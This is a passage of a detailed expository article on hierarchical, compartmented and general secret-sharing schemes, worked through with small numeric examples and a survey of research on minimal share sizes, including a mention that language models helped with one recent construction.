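This breaks the derivative scheme. The slope b + 2cx becomes just b, so every executive receives the same share, whether identities are assigned in order or at random. S1, E1 and E2 then have only two different equations between them, so they cannot recover the key.

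Shima and Doi (2017), in *A Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme over Finite Fields of Characteristic 2*, devised a way to take derivatives that works in these fields, and they optimised their software for thresholds 1 and 3, the thresholds in Rule H. They wanted a reliable way to delete data. Under Rule H, destroying both officers' shares makes the key unrecoverable, even if copies of the executives' shares survive in forgotten backups.

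Participants' identities could still prevent an authorised set from recovering the secret. Shima and Doi (2024), in *Hierarchical Secret-Sharing Scheme Based on XOR Operations*, argue that a practical scheme should rule out such lockouts in advance. Their XOR-based scheme works for any number of levels, and when three people must act, a simple condition on the identities is enough to prevent lockouts.

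## How can a rule require people from different groups?

Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives) is a compartmented rule, which divides the holders into groups and requires a minimum number from each. Extra people from one group cannot make up for a shortfall in another. In Simmons's treaty example, each country insists on two of its own controllers because it trusts them, but not unconditionally.

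In *Some Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, Brickell (1990) found ideal schemes for rules of this kind. As Tassa and Dyn state it, his version requires at least tᵢ members from each group i and at least t members overall, where t is at least the sum of the minimums. For Rule R the minimums are 1 and 2 and the total is 3, so any set that meets both minimums also meets the total.

A group's minimum can be zero. Rule H fits the definition with a minimum of one officer, a minimum of zero executives and a total of three, so it is both hierarchical and compartmented. Chintamani, Paul and Sa use a narrower definition that requires at least one person from every group, which excludes Rule H.

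### Sharing the key under Rule R

The dealer splits the secret, 17, into a random part for the officers, say 5, and the remainder, 12, for the executives. One officer is enough, so S1 and S2 both receive the 5. Two executives must cooperate, so the dealer hides the 12 in the line 12 + 4x and gives E1, E2 and E3 its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 20 and 24.

When S1, E1 and E2 meet, they multiply the executives' numbers by 2 and −1 to get 2 × 16 − 20 = 12, then add the officer's 5 to get 17.

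The three executives can also work out the 12, but the officers' part is a random number that none of them has seen. If the secret were 0, that part would be 19, and every other possible secret fits equally well. S1, S2 and E1 hold 5, 5 and 16. They know that the officers' part is 5, but they have only one point on the executives' line, which is not enough to determine it. If the secret were 0, the executives' part would be 26, and the line 26 + 21x also passes through E1's share, since 26 + 21 = 47, which is 16 modulo 31.

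The only other forbidden groups as large as these have E2 or E3 instead of E1, and the same argument covers them. Smaller forbidden groups know even less. Simmons uses this shortcut in his proofs, checking only the most damaging collusion.

The scheme is perfect, and it is also ideal because each holder has a single number. For a 256-bit key, the five shares take 160 bytes, the same as in a plain threshold scheme, even though no voting weights can express the rule. Existing holders keep their shares when someone new is appointed. A third officer gets another copy of the 5, and a fourth executive gets the line's value at 4, which is 28.

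Simmons arrived at the same idea through geometry. In the first of his two constructions, any two members of a team can work out a secret line in four-dimensional space. The two teams' lines together span a three-dimensional space, which meets a public line at the secret point. In the second construction, each team's line crosses the public line at its own point, and the secret is the sum of the two points. Each holder keeps one coordinate secret in both constructions, but Simmons preferred the second because each holder stores only two coordinates instead of four.

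His definition also covers rules under which not every group has to take part. Suppose a rule requires approval from any two of three groups. The dealer can treat each group as one holder in a 2-of-3 scheme. With the line 17 + 5x, the groups' parts are 22, 27 and 1. The dealer then shares each part among that group's members, using whatever threshold the group has chosen.

### Adding an overall total

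The board might instead require three people, including at least one officer and at least one executive. While S1 and S2 are the only officers, this is the same as Rule H, because any three people must include an executive. The two rules differ once the company appoints a third officer, S3, because only Rule H lets the three officers use the key by themselves.

The easiest way to enforce the new rule is to split the secret into three parts, for instance 5, 4 and 8. Every officer gets the 5 and every executive gets the 4. The dealer shares the 8 among all five people under a 3-of-5 scheme, here using the polynomial 8 + 2x + x². Three executives lack the 5, three officers would lack the 4, and an officer and an executive alone cannot recover the 8. Each person now stores two numbers, so a 256-bit key takes 320 bytes of storage across the five people. In *Compartmented Secret Sharing Based on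 the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, Iftene (2005) also extended Brickell's construction to rules where the total number of people required exceeds the sum of the group minimums, and proposed using remainders to shorten the shares.

Tassa and Dyn's scheme gives each holder only one number. Each group has its own line in the plane, as in their hierarchical scheme, but here the lines are parallel. With two groups and a convenient choice of coordinates, the scheme reduces to two straight-line formulas and one published number. For example, the officers' formula could be f(x) = 5 + 2x and the executives' g(x) = 12 + 4x, so that the secret is f(0) + g(0) = 17. The dealer gives each holder the value of their group's formula at their own point and publishes the sum f(6) + g(6), which is 22 modulo 31.

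| Holder | Point | Shares with three parts | Share in the ideal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 5 and 11 | 7 |
| S2 | 2 | 5 and 16 | 9 |
| E1 | 3 | 4 and 23 | 24 |
| E2 | 4 | 4 and 1 | 28 |
| E3 | 5 | 4 and 12 | 1 |

S1, S2 and E1 recover the key as follows:

1. The officers' shares, 7 and 9, determine f, so they know that f(0) = 5 and f(6) = 17.
2. Subtracting 17 from the published 22 gives g(6) = 5.
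3. E1's share says that g(3) = 24. Together with g(6) = 5, this determines g, and g(0) = 12.

An officer and two executives do the same in the other direction. Three executives know all of g and can work out f(6) from the published number, but a single value of f reveals nothing about f(0). Three officers would be in the same position with g.

Every holder needs a different point, even across groups. If an executive also had point 1, like S1, her share would be g(1) = 16, and they could add their shares to get 23, the value of the combined line f + g at 1. The published 22 is the line's value at 6. Two points determine a line, so these two people could work out the key.

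With two groups and thresholds this low, it is enough to give everyone a different nonzero point and leave the published point unassigned. Larger cases are harder to check. As with ranked rules, Brickell's dealer must test many combinations to find suitable identities, whereas Tassa and Dyn choose the points at random and consider testing unnecessary for a key of normal length.

In 2011, Farràs, Padró and colleagues treated the problem more generally in *Natural Generalizations of Threshold Secret Sharing*. If k of n people must act, suitable shares exist whenever the number system has more elements than there are ways to choose k items from n + 1. For three of five people that number is 20, so arithmetic modulo 31 is large enough. For ten of thirty it is 44,352,165, a 26-bit number. A number system large enough for a 256-bit key therefore easily meets the condition, but they knew of no efficient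 general method for constructing such shares or for checking that a proposed set of shares works.

### Capping a group's contribution

Minimums protect a weak group from being left out. Tassa and Dyn also studied how to prevent a strong group from dominating, and introduced rules that cap how many members of each group count towards the total. Extra members can still take part but don't affect the result, so the rule remains monotone.

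With two groups, caps and minimums are interchangeable. If three people must act and at least one must be an officer, then at most two executives can count towards the three. Rule R is equivalent to requiring a total of three, counting at most one officer and two executives. The rule "one officer, one executive, three people in all" caps each group at two. The ideal scheme above enforces these caps directly, since any two executives already determine g and a third adds nothing new.

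With three groups, caps can express a rule that minimums cannot. Suppose a company with security, legal and finance departments accepts any two people from different departments. This is a total of two with a cap of one per department. Any department can be absent, so every minimum would have to be zero, and then two lawyers could use the key by themselves. The shares for this rule are easy to produce. The dealer takes the 2-of-3 scheme with parts 22, 27 and 1 and gives everyone in a department the same part. Two lawyers then have only one distinct part between them, so they cannot recover the key.

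Now suppose the company requires four people, with at least one from each department. Caps cannot express this rule. Any department may supply two of the four, so each cap must be at least two. Two lawyers and two accountants could then act without anyone from security.

Farràs and colleagues proved that rules with both minimums and caps have ideal schemes. So do rules that set a minimum for each department and a cap for each division, and rules that rank the members within each group. Herranz and Sáez had earlier found ideal schemes for rules that require a certain number of people from a certain number of groups, without specifying which groups.

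### People with two roles

All these schemes assume that each person belongs to one group. Suppose S1 goes on leave and E1 becomes acting officer while remaining an executive. Under Rule R she needs the officers' number, 5, and S1 can tell it to her without involving the dealer or anyone else. E1 now holds 5 and 16, and E2 holds 20. Together they compute 2 × 16 − 20 + 5 = 17 and have the key. Read literally, the rule allows this, since one officer and two executives have taken part, but the board probably expected that to mean three people rather than two.

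Rule H does not have this problem when the dealer splits the key twice. E1 would receive a copy of the officers' number, but she would still have only one of the three shares needed for the other part.

The repair for Rule R is similar. The dealer adds a third part to the secret and shares it among all five people under a 3-of-5 scheme. Each person gets one share of this part, however many roles they have. If the parts are again 5, 4 and 8, the line for the executives' part is now 4 + 3x.

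| Holder | Officers' part (5) | Executives' part (4) | Headcount part (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | – | 11 |
| S2 | 5 | – | 16 |
| E1, acting officer | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| E2 | – | 10 | 1 |
| E3 | – | 13 | 12 |

E1 and E2 can recover the 5 and the 4, but they have only two of the three shares they need for the 8. Any third person completes the group. If that person is E3, E1 serves as the officer and E2 and E3 as the executives. If that person is S1 or S2, E1 counts as an executive.

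The scheme now uses eleven numbers instead of six, or 352 bytes instead of 192 for a 256-bit key, and is no longer ideal. The company also has to issue these shares before anyone takes a second role, because E1 and E2 can already recover the key from the old shares. The headcount works only if people keep their headcount shares to themselves. If S1 gives E1 both of his numbers instead of just the 5, she counts as two people.

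With three or more groups, checking each group's minimum and the total headcount may not be enough if some people belong to more than one group. *Interactive Secret Share Management* (Dragan, 2009) gives an example in which three groups require three, two and one people, and each person can fill only one place. Six people attend. Four belong only to the first group, one belongs to the first and second, and one belongs to the second and third. The groups therefore have five, two and one members present, which satisfies every minimum and the total of six. But the only member of the third group is also one of the two people the second group needs, so the six places cannot all be filled.

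Dragan's solution uses a trusted authority to search for a valid assignment of roles. The same authority creates the shares, collects them and reconstructs the secret, so the company would again depend completely on one person or machine.

The dealer can avoid this by adding a headcount for every combination of groups. Each combination must have at least as many members present, counting each person once, as the sum of its groups' minimums. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result in combinatorics, a valid assignment exists exactly when all these headcounts are met. In Dragan's example, the second and third groups together need three people, but only two of those present belong to either.

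Rule R has two groups, so the only combinations are the officers, the executives and both together, and the table has one part of the secret for each. Three groups have seven combinations, and the dealer would need a separate part for each. Someone in one group would then hold four shares, and someone in two groups would hold six.

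## Can every approval rule be turned into shares?

Any approval rule can be turned into shares as long as it is monotone, even if it belongs to none of the families covered by the schemes so far. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993) proved this in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* by giving holders several shares of a threshold scheme. Later methods do the same with fewer shares.

### One number for every forbidden group

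The dealer starts with the largest groups that the rule forbids, meaning those that would satisfy the rule if any absent holder joined. Rule R has four of them: the three executives together, and both officers with any one of the three executives. The dealer splits the secret, 17, into four random numbers that add up to 17, one for each forbidden group, and gives each number to every holder outside its group.

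| Forbidden group | Number | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| E1, E2, E3 | 5 | S1, S2 |
| S1, S2, E1 | 2 | E2, E3 |
| S1, S2, E2 | 7 | E1, E3 |
| S1, S2, E3 | 3 | E1, E2 |

S1, E1 and E2 together have all four numbers and can add them up. The three executives lack the 5, and S1, S2 and E1 lack the 2.

The same argument works for any monotone rule. An authorised set cannot fit inside a forbidden group, because the rule would then have to authorise that group too. So for each forbidden group, the authorised set has at least one member outside it, who holds that group's number. An unauthorised set fits inside one of the largest forbidden groups, so none of its members has that group's number. Since the missing number is random, the others reveal nothing about the total.

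This is essentially Shamir's cabinet with random numbers in place of locks, so the eleven scientists would again need 462 of them.

The dealer can also work from the authorised groups, splitting the secret afresh among the members of each minimal authorised set. Rule R has six such sets of three people, so this takes 18 numbers instead of eight. Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues note in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* that the size of the original shares is proportional to one list or the other. Either list can be very long even when the rule fits on one line.

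### Following the wording of the rule

Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, avoid the lists by writing the rule as a formula and passing the secret down through it. Rule R becomes "(S1 or S2) and (any two of E1, E2 and E3)". The dealer starts with the secret at the outermost connective and works inwards:

- At an OR, every branch receives a copy of the current number.
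- At an AND, the branches receive random numbers that add up to it.
- At a threshold, the branches receive Shamir shares of it.

Each number that reaches a holder's name becomes one of that holder's shares. For Rule R, this produces the five-number scheme from the previous section, in which each officer gets the 5 and the executives get shares of the 12.

How many numbers are needed depends on how the dealer writes the formula. Rule H can be written as "(S1 or S2) and (any three of the five)", which contains seven names and so needs seven numbers. It can also be written as "an officer and two executives, or both officers and one executive". This version authorises the same groups, but its formula contains ten names and so needs ten numbers.

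| Method | Numbers for Rule R | Numbers for Rule H |
|---|---|---|
| Split the key for each minimal authorised set | 18 | 27 |
| One number for each largest forbidden group | 8 | 23 |
| Shortest formula above | 5 | 7 |
| Ideal scheme | 5 | 5 |

The longer formula for Rule H also shows why every split needs fresh random numbers. Its OR copies the 17 to both branches. In the first branch, the officers receive 5 and the executives receive shares of 12. In the second, the dealer might split 17 into 3 for S1, 6 for S2 and 8 for every executive. If the dealer reused the 5 and gave every executive that instead of the 8, E1 and E2 could recover the 12 from the first branch, add the 5 and get 17 without an officer.

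Benaloh and Leichter prove secrecy one connective at a time, with fresh randomness for each sharing. If a group fails an OR, it fails every branch, and combining independent sharings of the same number doesn't help it. If it fails an AND, it is missing at least one summand. If it fails a threshold, it knows too few Shamir shares. The proof starts with single names and works outwards to the whole formula.

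Every monotone rule can be written as a formula of ANDs and ORs, since the dealer can always join the members of each minimal authorised set with ANDs and then join the sets with ORs. But for most rules on many people, even the shortest formula is enormous, and the shares grow with it.

### The rule as a matrix

Karchmer and Wigderson, in *On Span Programs*, describe a more general method, the monotone span program. This is a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers), not software, and each row is labelled with a holder's name. The program also has a fixed target vector, which can be any list of numbers the same length as a row, except all zeros. The program accepts a group if its members can multiply their rows by suitable numbers and add the results to get the target. In linear algebra terms, the target lies in the span of the group's rows.

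Karchmer and Wigderson use a target of all ones. *Linear Codes for Secret Sharing* (Fehr, 2025) uses a one followed by zeros, which is more convenient here because the secret then has its own column.

For Rule R, the target is (1, 0, 0). Each officer has the row (0, 1, 0), and executive j has the row (1, −1, j). The dealer lists the secret and two random numbers. With the numbers from the previous section, the list is (17, 5, 4). To compute each person's share, the dealer multiplies that person's row by the list, entry by entry, and adds the products.

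| Holder | Row | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| S2 | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| E1 | (1, −1, 1) | 17 − 5 + 4 | 16 |
| E2 | (1, −1, 2) | 17 − 5 + 8 | 20 |
| E3 | (1, −1, 3) | 17 − 5 + 12 | 24 |

When S1, E1 and E2 meet, they look for multipliers a, b and c that turn their rows into the target. Each column gives one equation:

- First column: b + c = 1
- Second column: a − b − c = 0
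- Third column: b + 2c = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c = −1, so b = 2 and a = 1. These are the group's reconstruction coefficients, and applying them to the shares gives 5 + 2 × 16 − 20 = 17.

This works because each share was calculated from its row. If a combination of rows gives (1, 0, 0), the same combination of shares gives one times the secret plus zero times each random number. The coefficients depend only on the matrix and on who is present, so anyone can work them out in advance without seeing a share.

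Some groups need to divide, which modulo 31 means finding a whole number that gives the right product. For S2, E1 and E3, the third equation becomes b + 3c = 0, so 2c = −1. The solution is c = 15, because 2 × 15 = 30, which is −1 modulo 31. Then b is −14, which is 17 modulo 31, and a is again 1. The group computes 5 + 17 × 16 + 15 × 24 = 637, which leaves remainder 17. If E2 also attends, the group can multiply his share by zero.

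A scheme is linear if every authorised set can recover the secret as a fixed weighted sum of its shares. *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) describes linear schemes and monotone span programs as equivalent, so a matrix can represent any linear scheme. In Shamir's 3-of-5 scheme, the holder at point i has the row (1, i, i²). In Tassa's version of Rule H, an officer with identity v has the row (1, v, v²), and an executive with identity w has the row (0, 1, 2w), the derivative of (1, w, w²). A holder with several shares has one row for each share.

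### Why a forbidden group learns nothing

Suppose the dealer had shared the secret 18 instead of 17, with the list (18, 6, 4) instead of (17, 5, 4). The executives' shares would have been the same, because executive j would have received 18 − 6 + 4j, which equals 17 − 5 + 4j.

The difference between the two lists is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying it by any executive's row gives 1 − 1 + 0 × j = 0, so adding it to the dealer's list raises the secret by one without changing the executives' shares. Adding it again gives the secret 19, and after 31 steps every possible secret has appeared once.

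For S1, S2 and E1, the vector is (1, 0, −1). Its dot product with an officer's row is 0, and with E1's row it is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The dealer's list becomes (18, 5, 3), the officers still have 5, and E1 still has 18 − 5 + 3 = 16. E2's share would fall from 20 to 19, so the argument no longer works once E2 joins the group.

Karchmer and Wigderson use such a vector to prove that every secret remains equally likely. The lists that would have given the group its shares fall into batches of 31, each produced by repeatedly adding the vector to one list, and every batch contains exactly one list for each possible secret. Since the dealer chose the random entries uniformly, the group's shares were equally likely to result from any secret.

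No authorised group can have a vector like this. If the vector gave zero with every row in the group, it would also give zero with any combination of those rows, including the target. Its first entry would then be zero, so adding it could not change the secret. Conversely, if the rows cannot produce the target, a suitable vector always exists, by linear algebra. Every group therefore either recovers the whole secret or learns nothing about it. A mistake in the matrix may result in the wrong rule, but it cannot let a group narrow the secret to a few candidates, as the short moduli did in the remainder scheme.

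This makes a matrix easy to audit. For Rule R, an auditor needs reconstruction coefficients for the six minimal authorised sets and a vector for each of the four largest forbidden groups. The remaining two vectors are (1, 0, 15) for S1, S2 and E2, and (1, 0, 10) for S1, S2 and E3. These ten checks cover all 32 possible groups, including the empty one, because extra members of an authorised set can be ignored and a vector that works for a group also works for all its subsets.

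### From a written policy to a matrix

The company can translate its policy into a matrix as follows.

1. List the holders by name, then the minimal authorised sets and the largest forbidden groups. The board should approve these lists as well as the wording, because people who agree on a sentence may disagree about whether S1, S2 and E1 can use the key.
2. Write the policy as a formula with ANDs, ORs and thresholds, using brackets to show what belongs together.
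3. Start with the row (1) at the outermost connective. At an OR, copy the current row to every branch. At an AND of two branches, add a column, then give one branch a row of zeros ending in 1 and the other the current row followed by −1.
4. At a threshold of k, add k − 1 columns. Branch i receives the current row followed by i, i² and so on up to the power k − 1. Rows elsewhere in the formula get zeros in the new columns.
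5. When a row reaches a name, label it with that name. Then find the coefficients and vectors for the groups in the first step, using the same arithmetic as the real system.

For Rule R, the AND turns (1) into (0, 1) for the officers and (1, −1) for the executives. The OR copies (0, 1) to both officers. The threshold of two adds a third column, so executive j's row is (1, −1, j) and each officer's row is (0, 1, 0).

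The matrix has one row for every name in the formula, counting repeats. The shorter formula for Rule H gives a matrix with seven rows and four columns. Tassa's scheme needs only five rows and three columns, so a direct translation does not always produce the smallest matrix.

Fehr compared the two aims in a master's thesis at the University of Bern. One program searched for ideal schemes and became impractical beyond about 15 participants because it had to list the forbidden groups. The other used an algorithm by Liu, Cao and Wong that translates nested thresholds directly into a matrix. On the Stellar blockchain, each machine chooses which organisations it relies on and how many of their machines must agree. For one such machine, the second program produced a matrix of 21 rows and 12 columns.

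A rule requiring five of seven organisations, each represented by two of its three machines, would give a matrix of that size. The rule has 5,103 minimal authorised sets of ten machines, so splitting the key separately for each set would take 51,030 numbers instead of 21, one for each machine. In ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption, the same kind of matrix can also express a rule attached to an encrypted file.

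### Mistakes that change the rule

Even if the mathematics is correct, the shares will enforce the wrong rule if the formula differs from what the board meant. For example, someone might write Rule R as "S1 or S2 and two executives". Software that evaluates AND before OR would interpret this as "S1, or else S2 and two executives", and S1 would receive the secret itself. This error would show up immediately in the audit, because S1's row would be the target.

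"And/or" is worse because the "and" has no effect. Any group that satisfies the "and" also satisfies the "or". If a policy asks for approval by "an officer and/or two executives", one officer can use the key alone, and so can two executives together.

Listing one person under two titles causes a different problem. Suppose the policy lists the executives as E1, E2, E3 and the chair of the risk committee, who is also E2. The dealer makes four shares of the executives' part, and E2 receives both 20 and 28, the values at points 2 and 4. He can compute the executives' part by himself, as 2 × 20 − 28 = 12, so he and one officer can recover the key. Listing someone twice isn't always wrong, since the seven-name formula for Rule H deliberately lists each officer twice, but the company has to check the minimal authorised sets by person, not by title.

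A rule can change as the organisation grows, even if nobody edits the formula. "Two executives" and "a majority of the executives" mean the same thing when there are three executives, but a majority of four is three. If the company appoints E4 and gives her a share under the old matrix, an officer and two executives can still use the key. *Evolving* secret sharing, which *Taming Adaptive Security and New Access Structures in Evolving Secret Sharing* (2025) extends to new kinds of rule, would not fix this. It lets a dealer admit people without knowing the final number and without updating old shares, but S1, E1 and E2 already have enough data to recover the key, and nothing the dealer gives E4 can change that.

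The dealer can also run out of numbers to assign. Modulo 31, a thirty-first executive would have the row (1, −1, 31), which is the same as (1, −1, 0). Adding an officer's row, (0, 1, 0), gives the target, so that executive and one officer could recover the key without a second executive. A prime large enough for a 256-bit key prevents this in practice, but software that shares a key one byte at a time has only 255 nonzero points to assign at any one threshold.

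## How large do the shares have to be?

Rules R and H took between 5 and 27 numbers for the same five people, depending on the method. Five is the minimum, because every holder matters under both rules and no useful share in a perfect scheme can be smaller than the secret. Other rules require some shares to be larger than the secret. For the hardest rules on many people, the best known lower and upper limits on share size are still very far apart.

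### Why a useful share is never smaller than the secret

Karnin and colleagues counted the candidates that a share rules out. *The Size of a Share Must Be Large* (Csirmaz, 1997) uses entropy instead, which also works for harder rules. Let f(A) = H(A)/H(S) be the amount of information in group A's shares, measured in units of the secret. In the five-number scheme for Rule R, f(S1, E1) is 2, but f(S1, S2) is only 1 because the officers hold copies of the same number.

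The proof needs three facts:

- The total f(A) never falls when someone joins the group.
- A newcomer adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group inside it, because the large group may already have some of what the newcomer brings.
- If newcomers turn a forbidden group A into an authorised one, the total rises by at least 1. A's shares reveal nothing about the secret, so A's shares and the secret together amount to f(A) + 1, and the enlarged group has all of that.

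Take any holder x who matters, meaning that some forbidden group becomes authorised when x joins. By the last fact, x adds at least 1 to that group. But x cannot add more to that group than to an empty one, and what x adds to an empty group is f(x), the size of x's own share. So f(x) is at least 1. A holder whose presence never makes a difference needs no share.

### Four people in a chain

Every rule for three people has an ideal scheme, because a formula with thresholds can express it using each name at most once. The smallest standard exception has four holders, and its minimal authorised sets are the pairs 1-2, 2-3 and 3-4. A company might want this rule if the four worked consecutive shifts and approval required two people from neighbouring shifts.

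The proof that someone needs a longer share uses one more inequality. If two groups A and B are authorised but their overlap is forbidden, then f(A) + f(B) is at least f(A∪B) + f(A∩B) + 1. This follows from applying the rule about newcomers after adding the secret to every group, because the secret adds 1 to the forbidden overlap's total and nothing to an authorised group's.

The argument tracks how much holders 2 and 3 jointly add to different groups:

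1. Holders 1 and 4 cannot use the key, but all four people can. So 2 and 3 add at least 1 to the group 1, 4.
2. The groups 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 4 are authorised, but their overlap, 1 and 3, is not. Therefore f(123) + f(134) ≥ f(1234) + f(13) + 1. The rule about newcomers also gives f(13) + f(14) ≥ f(134) + f(1). Adding these and cancelling leaves f(123) − f(1) ≥ f(1234) − f(14) + 1, so 2 and 3 add at least 2 to holder 1 alone.
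3. The pairs 1-2 and 2-3 are authorised, but holder 2 alone is not. The same two inequalities give f(23) ≥ f(123) − f(1) + 1, which is at least 3.

Holders 2 and 3 therefore have at least three units between them, so one of them must have a share at least 1.5 times as large as the secret.

That ratio is exact, because the dealer can achieve it by sharing two numbers at once, such as the two halves of a key. Suppose the numbers are 17 and 20.

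| Holder | Numbers for the 17 | Numbers for the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 and 11 |
| 3 | 12 and 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

The secret here is the pair of numbers 17 and 20. Holder 2 can recover the 17 with either neighbour by adding 5 to the 12 that holders 1 and 3 both store, and holders 3 and 4 can recover it by adding 7 and 10. Holders 1 and 2 recover the 20 by adding 4 and 16, and holder 3 can recover it with either neighbour by adding 9 to the 11 that holders 2 and 4 both store. Holders 2 and 3 therefore store three numbers each, and holders 1 and 4 store two. If the secret is a 256-bit key split into two 128-bit halves, holders 2 and 3 store 384 bits each, and holders 1 and 4 store 256 bits each.

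Capocelli, De Santis and Vaccaro had already found a four-person rule with the 1.5 bound. Csirmaz demonstrates the bound on a slightly different rule, which is a weighted threshold rule. A president has three votes, two vice-presidents have two each and an executive has one, and approval requires five votes. The minimal authorised sets are the president with either vice-president, and both vice-presidents with the executive. The three steps above work here too, with the president and one vice-president in place of holders 2 and 3, so a weighted threshold rule can lack an ideal scheme.

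### Which rules are ideal?

Brickell and Davenport connected ideal schemes to matroids, which are an abstract version of linear independence. A matroid is a set of elements with a rank for every subset. Ranks are whole numbers, and a single element has rank at most 1. As with f, adding an element never lowers a set's rank, and it raises the rank of a large set by no more than it raises the rank of a smaller set inside it.

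Brickell and Davenport showed that f takes only whole-number values in an ideal scheme where every holder matters. The holders and the secret together therefore form a matroid, and a group is authorised exactly when adding the secret leaves its rank unchanged. A rule that arises this way is called a port of the matroid. For Rule R, the ranks come from the matrix in the previous section. The three executives' rows have rank 2, and adding the target raises it to 3. The rows of S1, E1 and E2 already have rank 3, and adding the target leaves it at 3.

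The chain fails this test, because two elements of a matroid cannot have a joint rank of 3. Jaume Martí-Farré and Carles Padró later proved that every rule that is not a matroid port needs some share at least 1.5 times as large as the secret, so no such rule can do better than the chain.

In the other direction, a matroid yields an ideal scheme if some matrix over a finite field has the same ranks, since the dealer can use its rows to make the shares. Some matroids, such as the Vámos matroid, have no such matrix. The Vámos matroid has eight points, which can be pictured as two points on each of four lines, A, B, C and D. Its ranks require every pair of lines except C and D to lie in a common plane, and no three lines to lie in the same plane. This is impossible in ordinary geometry. Line C shares a plane with A and another with B but lies outside the plane of A and B, so it must pass through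 the point where A and B meet (at infinity if they are parallel). Line D must pass through that point for the same reason, so C and D also share a plane, which contradicts the requirement.

This rules out a linear ideal scheme for the Vámos matroid, and Paul Seymour proved in 1992 that no other kind of ideal scheme exists for it either. If one of its points is the secret and the other seven are the holders, the resulting rule passes Brickell and Davenport's test but has no ideal scheme.

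Relaxing secrecy slightly can sometimes make the shares almost as small as the secret. *Polynomial Secret Sharing Schemes and Algebraic Matroids* (Beimel, Farràs and Moya, 2026) studies matroids whose dependences come from polynomial equations. Some of their ports have no ideal scheme, but every port has statistically secure schemes whose shares approach the size of the secret. Statistical security allows a negligible leak or error. The result does not cover the Vámos matroid, which is not algebraic.

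*Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing* (Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb, 2008) gives a complete answer for weighted threshold rules. It proves that such a rule is ideal only if it is a hierarchical rule of Simmons's kind (where meeting the threshold of any one level is enough), one of certain rules that divide the holders into three classes, or a combination of two smaller ideal weighted rules. Rule H has voting weights for the original five holders and is ideal, as Tassa's scheme shows. The president's five-vote rule is none of these, so it is not ideal.

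### Upper limits for the hardest rules

For large groups, researchers measure the worst case by an exponent c, where a scheme for n people needs shares about 2^(cn) times as large as the secret. Share size doubles with each additional person if c = 1, and with every two additional people if c = 0.5.

The general methods of the 1980s and 1990s all had an exponent of 1 in the worst case. Their shares grew with the size of the formula or matrix that described the rule, and several researchers suspected that no scheme could avoid this. In *Breaking the Circuit-Size Barrier in Secret Sharing*, Liu and Vaikuntanathan (2018) lowered the exponent slightly, to 0.994. They started from protocols for conditional disclosure of secrets, in which several parties each send one message to a referee, who learns a secret only if the parties' inputs satisfy a condition. Applebaum and colleagues reached 0.892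 a year later, and Nir lists the later records.

| Year | Best exponent, any scheme | Best exponent, linear schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 2019 | 0.892 | 0.942 |
| 2020 | 0.637 | 0.762 |
| 2021 | 0.585 | 0.7576 |
| 2025 | unchanged | 0.7563 |
| August 2026 | 0.496 | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | 0.494 | 0.5 |

The linear scheme behind the 2026 figures works as follows for Rule R. The dealer draws a random number, called a pad, for each of the eight sets of executives, including the empty one, and gives it to every executive outside that set. Then, for each set of officers, the dealer masks the secret by adding the pads of all the executive sets that are forbidden when combined with those officers. The dealer splits the masked secret into additive shares for the officers in the set. For the empty set of officers, every executive gets a copy of the masked secret.

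S1 on his own needs two executives, so his masked secret contains the pads for the empty set and for each single executive. E1 and E2 have all four of these between them. If only E1 attends, the pad for E1 is missing, because the dealer gave it only to the other two. Every forbidden group lacks a pad for the same reason: nobody present has the one for the exact set of executives attending.

Each officer stores two numbers and each executive five, for a total of 19, which is enough for any monotone rule on five people. With thirty people, nobody needs more than 16,385 numbers, or about half a megabyte for a 256-bit key. Using one number for every largest forbidden group, as Ito and colleagues did, could take 2.5 gigabytes per person. With sixty people, even the new scheme takes 17 gigabytes per person.

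Linear schemes cannot have a smaller worst-case exponent, because there are too many rules and too few small matrices. There are C(n, n/2) groups of n/2 people, a number close to 2^n. Each group can be authorised or not, so there are at least 2 to the power C(n, n/2) different rules. A matrix with m rows needs at most m columns, so modulo 31 there are at most 31 to the power m² matrices, not counting the choice of row labels. To cover all the rules, m² must be close to 2^n, so m must be close to 2^(n/2). *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026, revised version) extends this limit to all number fields at once.

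Counting does not identify a particular hard rule, but *Rank Measures and Exponential Lower Bounds for Multilinear Secret Sharing* (Khazaei, 2026, preprint) gives an explicit family of rules with exponentially large shares. The result also covers schemes that share several numbers together, as the dealer did for the chain.

Nir gets below 0.5 by using non-linear sharing for groups close to half of all the holders and linear schemes for the rest. The improvement matters more for theory than for practice. For thirty people, going from 0.5 to 0.494 reduces the estimated share size by about 12 per cent, and the estimate ignores other factors that could easily be larger.

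Nir's paper is also a preprint, and language models contributed to its central construction. Nir asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a research plan, then passed ideas between it and Claude Fable 5. Successive versions lowered the linear exponent to 0.73, then two-thirds, then a half. Nir and GPT-5.6 Sol then simplified the scheme. Nir reports checking all the proofs manually.

### Lower limits for the hardest rules

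Counting arguments give no useful lower limit on share size for schemes in general, because even short shares allow more possible schemes than there are rules. The known lower limits extend the argument used for the chain.

In that argument, two holders had at least three units between them, one for each non-empty subset of the pair. Csirmaz extends this to k holders by building rules that involve 2^k − 2 other people and require the k holders to have at least 2^k − 1 units between them. With nine people, three of them have at least seven units, so someone's share is at least 7/3 times the size of the secret. With n people, the largest share is at least about n/log n times the size of the secret. A related construction by Csirmaz includes many copies of the holders with large shares, which makes the total size of all shares at least about n²/log n times the size of the secret.

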